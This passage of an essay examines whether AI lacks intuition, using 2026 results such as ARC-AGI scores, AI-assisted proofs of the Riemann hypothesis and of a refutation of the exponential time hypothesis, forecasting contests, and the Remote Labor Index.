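Chollet's ARC tests are meant to measure how well a system adapts to new tasks, so that practice alone isn't enough to succeed. ARC-AGI-2 uses coloured grids like those described earlier. ARC-AGI-3 uses small games in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing.

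| Test | Earlier score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (frontier models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | – | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The earlier scores come from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), which also reports that people could solve all of the new games. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the later scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both November 2026).

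The test setup, which is the software between the model and the game, can affect, for example, how much of its earlier reasoning a model can still use. Astra scored 29.7 percentage points higher with the adapted setup than with the standard one, so the standard setup understated what the model could do. Leela's forgotten puzzles also showed that a failure doesn't always mean an ability is missing.

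The adapted setup can't explain why scores on the standard setup rose from under 1% to 70.3%. That improvement must come mainly from the models, through better training, longer reasoning during the test, or both. To separate the two, a tester would have to run the same model with its reasoning switched off, much as researchers remove the tree search from a chess program. Reasoning probably matters a great deal, since Claude Opus 4.5 solved only half as many competition problems without it. But a player new to one of these games can't look far ahead without knowing what the moves do, so they also need good judgment about what to try.

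A high score would also be weaker evidence of what Chollet calls skill-acquisition efficiency if developers trained their models on thousands of similar games. Even so, the earlier scores of under 1% were poor forecasts. They accurately described the models of March 2026, but anyone who took them for a lasting limit was wrong within eight months.

### How far away did the Riemann hypothesis seem?

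The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on November 20, 2026, found with the company's model Claude. Several other famous problems had already been solved that year. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, counts about three famous open problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI.

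Counts like this may mislead, because AI might be solving only the famous problems that happen to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), points out that this objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as the sign of a dangerously capable AI.

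Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) collects several forecasts. In September 2024, the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem. About a month before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050. Only days before, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035. Mowshowitz adds that it had been in the 2040s as recently as July, but he thinks the comparison is slightly unfair because many people on the site don't keep their forecasts up to date.

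Claude did no better. When someone asked it how likely such a proof was within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and called any figure above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof that may already exist.

These forecasts show how surprising the proof was, but most of them don't test a theory about intuition. The Metaculus question, for instance, covered proofs by people as well as machines, and forecasters could predict a date without explaining why the proof would take that long. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow made a more specific forecast in 2022, when he wrote that we were a long way from an AI that could take one of his papers, fill in the details and verify the proof. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that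 he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself in less than five years.

Some people responded that the Riemann hypothesis must have been easier than it looked. They may be right, but nobody predicted this beforehand, and people could say the same of any solved problem. A critic who relies on this response should say now which open problems are hard enough to need real intuition.

### What did it take to find the proofs?

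A computer can't find proofs like these by trying every possible argument. Pagel describes AI systems that work more like a research team. They draw on published mathematics, choose a strategy, break the problem into smaller claims, and run many attempts in parallel, while some agents supervise others and end attempts that are failing. This is search, but it works only if the systems are good at choosing what to try.

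The clearest figures concern 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. Each condition has three parts, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With 100 variables, there are about 10^30 combinations to try. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some fixed number above zero. If this conjecture, known as the exponential time hypothesis, is true, the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of variables, however clever the method.

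Systems at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted this in October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The factor multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any fixed c. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and the hidden constant ignored, it is 1 for 65,536 variables and still 0.66 for 2^100 variables. Fortnow expects that no version of the algorithm will beat the programs people already use for such problems.

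According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 10.5 million words, or about 700 hours of reading for a person. If an average attempt took 10,000 tokens, the model made 1,400 attempts, fewer than the 1,600 simulations AlphaGo Zero ran to choose a single move in training.

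The comparison is loose because one attempt at a proof involves far more work than one simulation in Go, and the 14 million tokens exclude the model's training and possibly earlier failed runs. Still, a mathematician could write down vastly more than 1,400 arguments, so the model must have been very selective. It had judgment in the same sense that AlphaGo's policy network did. Lean checks every step of a formal proof to determine whether it is valid, much as the rules of Go determine who won a finished game.

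The Unique Games Conjecture, which also concerns how hard problems are to solve, implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard method, unless P equals NP. The proof was part of OpenAI's release of several hundred results on October 6. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) attributes the papers to an unreleased internal model. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who reports that most of the results came from a single prompt. This indicates that people steered the model very little, but not how much it searched, because a single prompt can set off a long run with many attempts.

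Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, was struck by how strange the central idea was. In messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, published in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), she wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", meaning a new way to encode information so that a test can detect errors in it. The code is recursive, and is neither of the two a specialist would have expected.

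Her reaction is evidence that the model did not simply retrieve a stored solution, because nobody had published this construction. The model could still have learned during training how to find such constructions, and it may have tried many other codes first. Moshkovitz also suspects that there is a proof using a more natural code. The model's approach worked, though it was apparently not the one an expert would have chosen.

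A mathematician was involved throughout the work on the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) gives Alpöge's timeline as October 6 to November 16, though Kakaes writes of months of guided, repeated attempts. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a related problem about curves. Stepanov's method needs polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, as x² does twice at x = 0. Mathematicians usually detect this repetition, called multiplicity, by differentiating. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because there is no ordinary way to differentiate them.

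Alpöge writes that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting for them. Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the primes up to X, it suggested a chain of length √X, so a sum up to a million would need a chain of 1,000. Alpöge writes that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of similar moments.

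If a person had made that suggestion, we would probably call it intuition, but Alpöge's account doesn't show how Claude reached it. Claude might have seen at once that √X was right, worked it out step by step, or tried other lengths that failed. The account does show that Claude did more than check a human plan, though it had help with what Dreyfus called zeroing in, since Alpöge pointed it towards the right area.

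### Do the proofs give insight?

Many mathematicians object that nobody understands the new proofs. Alpöge released his as 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable paper, and says he has not mastered large parts of it. The mathematician Brian Conrad called this "frankly completely outrageous". *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026) disagrees. It argues that an author can now produce a proof without understanding it, and that since mathematicians have the proof, "the work on RH can begin".

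Some of the difficulty is simply the proof's length. Alpöge first said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Five days after the announcement, a group at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. It passed all the machine checks that Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide for readers, but its argument depends on 13 statements that it doesn't prove.

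The 3-SAT result became easier to understand even faster. Two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and a month later Cook (2026) reported an even simpler one in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. So a proof that gives little insight at first can still lead to insight later.

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must do more than pass a machine check. For most of history, a person who proved a theorem had to understand why it was true and could pass that understanding on. They want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share, understand and learn from, which excludes the AI results so far. This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but it isn't evidence about what AI can do. Under their definition, the Riemann hypothesis would still be true, and Claude would still have helped to establish it.

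Whether a proof gives insight is also separate from whether finding it took judgment. As a graduate student in 1985, Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind it, "I had nothing", he recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). That doesn't mean Håstad found the proof without judgment. Conversely, a computer could go through every possible formal proof in order of length, using no judgment, and might find one short and clear enough to teach us something.

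In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) compares AI proofs to chess networks, which can beat a grandmaster even though no one can look at their weights and say what insight about chess they use. Researchers have since explained parts of how one such network, Leela, plays. Mathematicians have a better starting point for understanding an AI's proof, because they can inspect every step of a Lean proof.

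Bessis (2026) makes a different argument in *The fall of the theorem economy*, written in April, before the biggest of these results. He says the hard part of mathematics is often sensing that a certain kind of theorem should exist and finding the concepts that make it easy to state. In one of his own papers, the real achievement was the definitions. He knew the main theorem was true as soon as he thought of it, and the proof was straightforward.

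The autumn's proofs test only part of Bessis's claim about which work needs intuition. Moshkovitz's description suggests that a model can invent a new concept when it needs one to reach a known goal, but people had chosen the goals long before. The proofs don't show whether a model can pick out a new question that will matter to mathematicians for decades, and finding out would take years.

### Predicting events

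Mathematical results have a definite answer that a computer can check, but nobody forecasting world events can search through the possible futures and confirm which one is right. Kahneman and Klein used long-term political forecasting as an example of a task where even experts can't develop trustworthy intuition.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026). Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a separate comparison of ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring 2026 round, but a year before that it was 20 points.

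On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the machines did, such as 61% instead of 50%. A 0.26-point lead corresponds to 50.1% instead of 50%.

A critic who said that machines lacked the judgment to forecast as well as experts would have been right in 2025 and wrong a year later. But these results don't isolate intuition, because people and machines compete with all their methods available. An AI forecaster can read a great deal of news, reason at length and average many attempts, and the professionals also have time to research and combine their views. Either side could therefore be better at quick judgment. The results also don't show that AI can predict the unpredictable, since matching the best forecasters isn't hard on questions where everyone does poorly.

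### Work without an answer key

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete paid freelance projects at least as well as a professional did. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

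Fable's score is a large improvement, but its work still fell short of the professional's on 59% of the projects. In 2024 the mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that if AI ever proved the Riemann hypothesis, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". AI has now proved it, yet the best publicly tested agent still does worse than a competent freelancer on most projects. The proof came from an unreleased model, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that ability in mathematics doesn't automatically carry over to other work.

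In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to tell whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or the final score of a game. Someone has to judge the result of an open-ended task, such as designing a brochure that a client will like.

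When results can be checked, developers can train a model by letting it make millions of attempts and rewarding the successful ones. When the model is in use, it can try many approaches and discard those that fail. But checking only helps with attempts that someone makes, which may be why self-play never corrected KataGo's mistake about rings.

How easily results can be checked explains the record better than the idea that AI lacks intuition. Go seemed to need more intuition than almost any other game, yet it has a final score, and AI mastered it in 2016. Finding a proof takes considerable judgment, but Lean can check the result. Forecasts can also be checked once the outcome is known, and AI has caught up with professional forecasters too. Freelance projects are much harder to score, and AI still does worse on them than people do.

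However, open-ended projects differ from mathematics in other ways. They involve several kinds of file and software, and an agent can fail by delivering a damaged or incomplete file, which has little to do with judgment or verification. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The chasm may be temporary, especially if models become reliable judges of one another's work.

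### Forecasts that still stand

Fortnow has given up predicting what AI will prove next, except that he still believes P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. The problem asks whether every puzzle whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve, so it is partly about whether a long search can always be avoided. Mowshowitz quotes a report that prediction markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% a week earlier, and he calls the jump an overreaction. If an AI solves the problem without much human guidance, Fortnow will have been wrong about another limit on AI.

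Bessis's view that the deepest intuition lies in choosing concepts has also not been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it. The same is true of any claim about taste or originality made without specifying what would count as success. Aaronson, by contrast, has made a clear prediction. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him as saying that he never expects anyone to need him to prove another theorem.

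The most successful forecasts describe how AI will fail, rather than ruling out success in a whole field. In 1988 the Dreyfus brothers warned that networks might generalize in ways that people would find unreasonable, and KataGo's defeats by amateur-level opponents fit that description. Nielsen warned in 2016 that networks might capture some kinds of intuition much better than others. He also asked whether they would soon learn the judgment used in mathematical proofs, but he didn't give a date.
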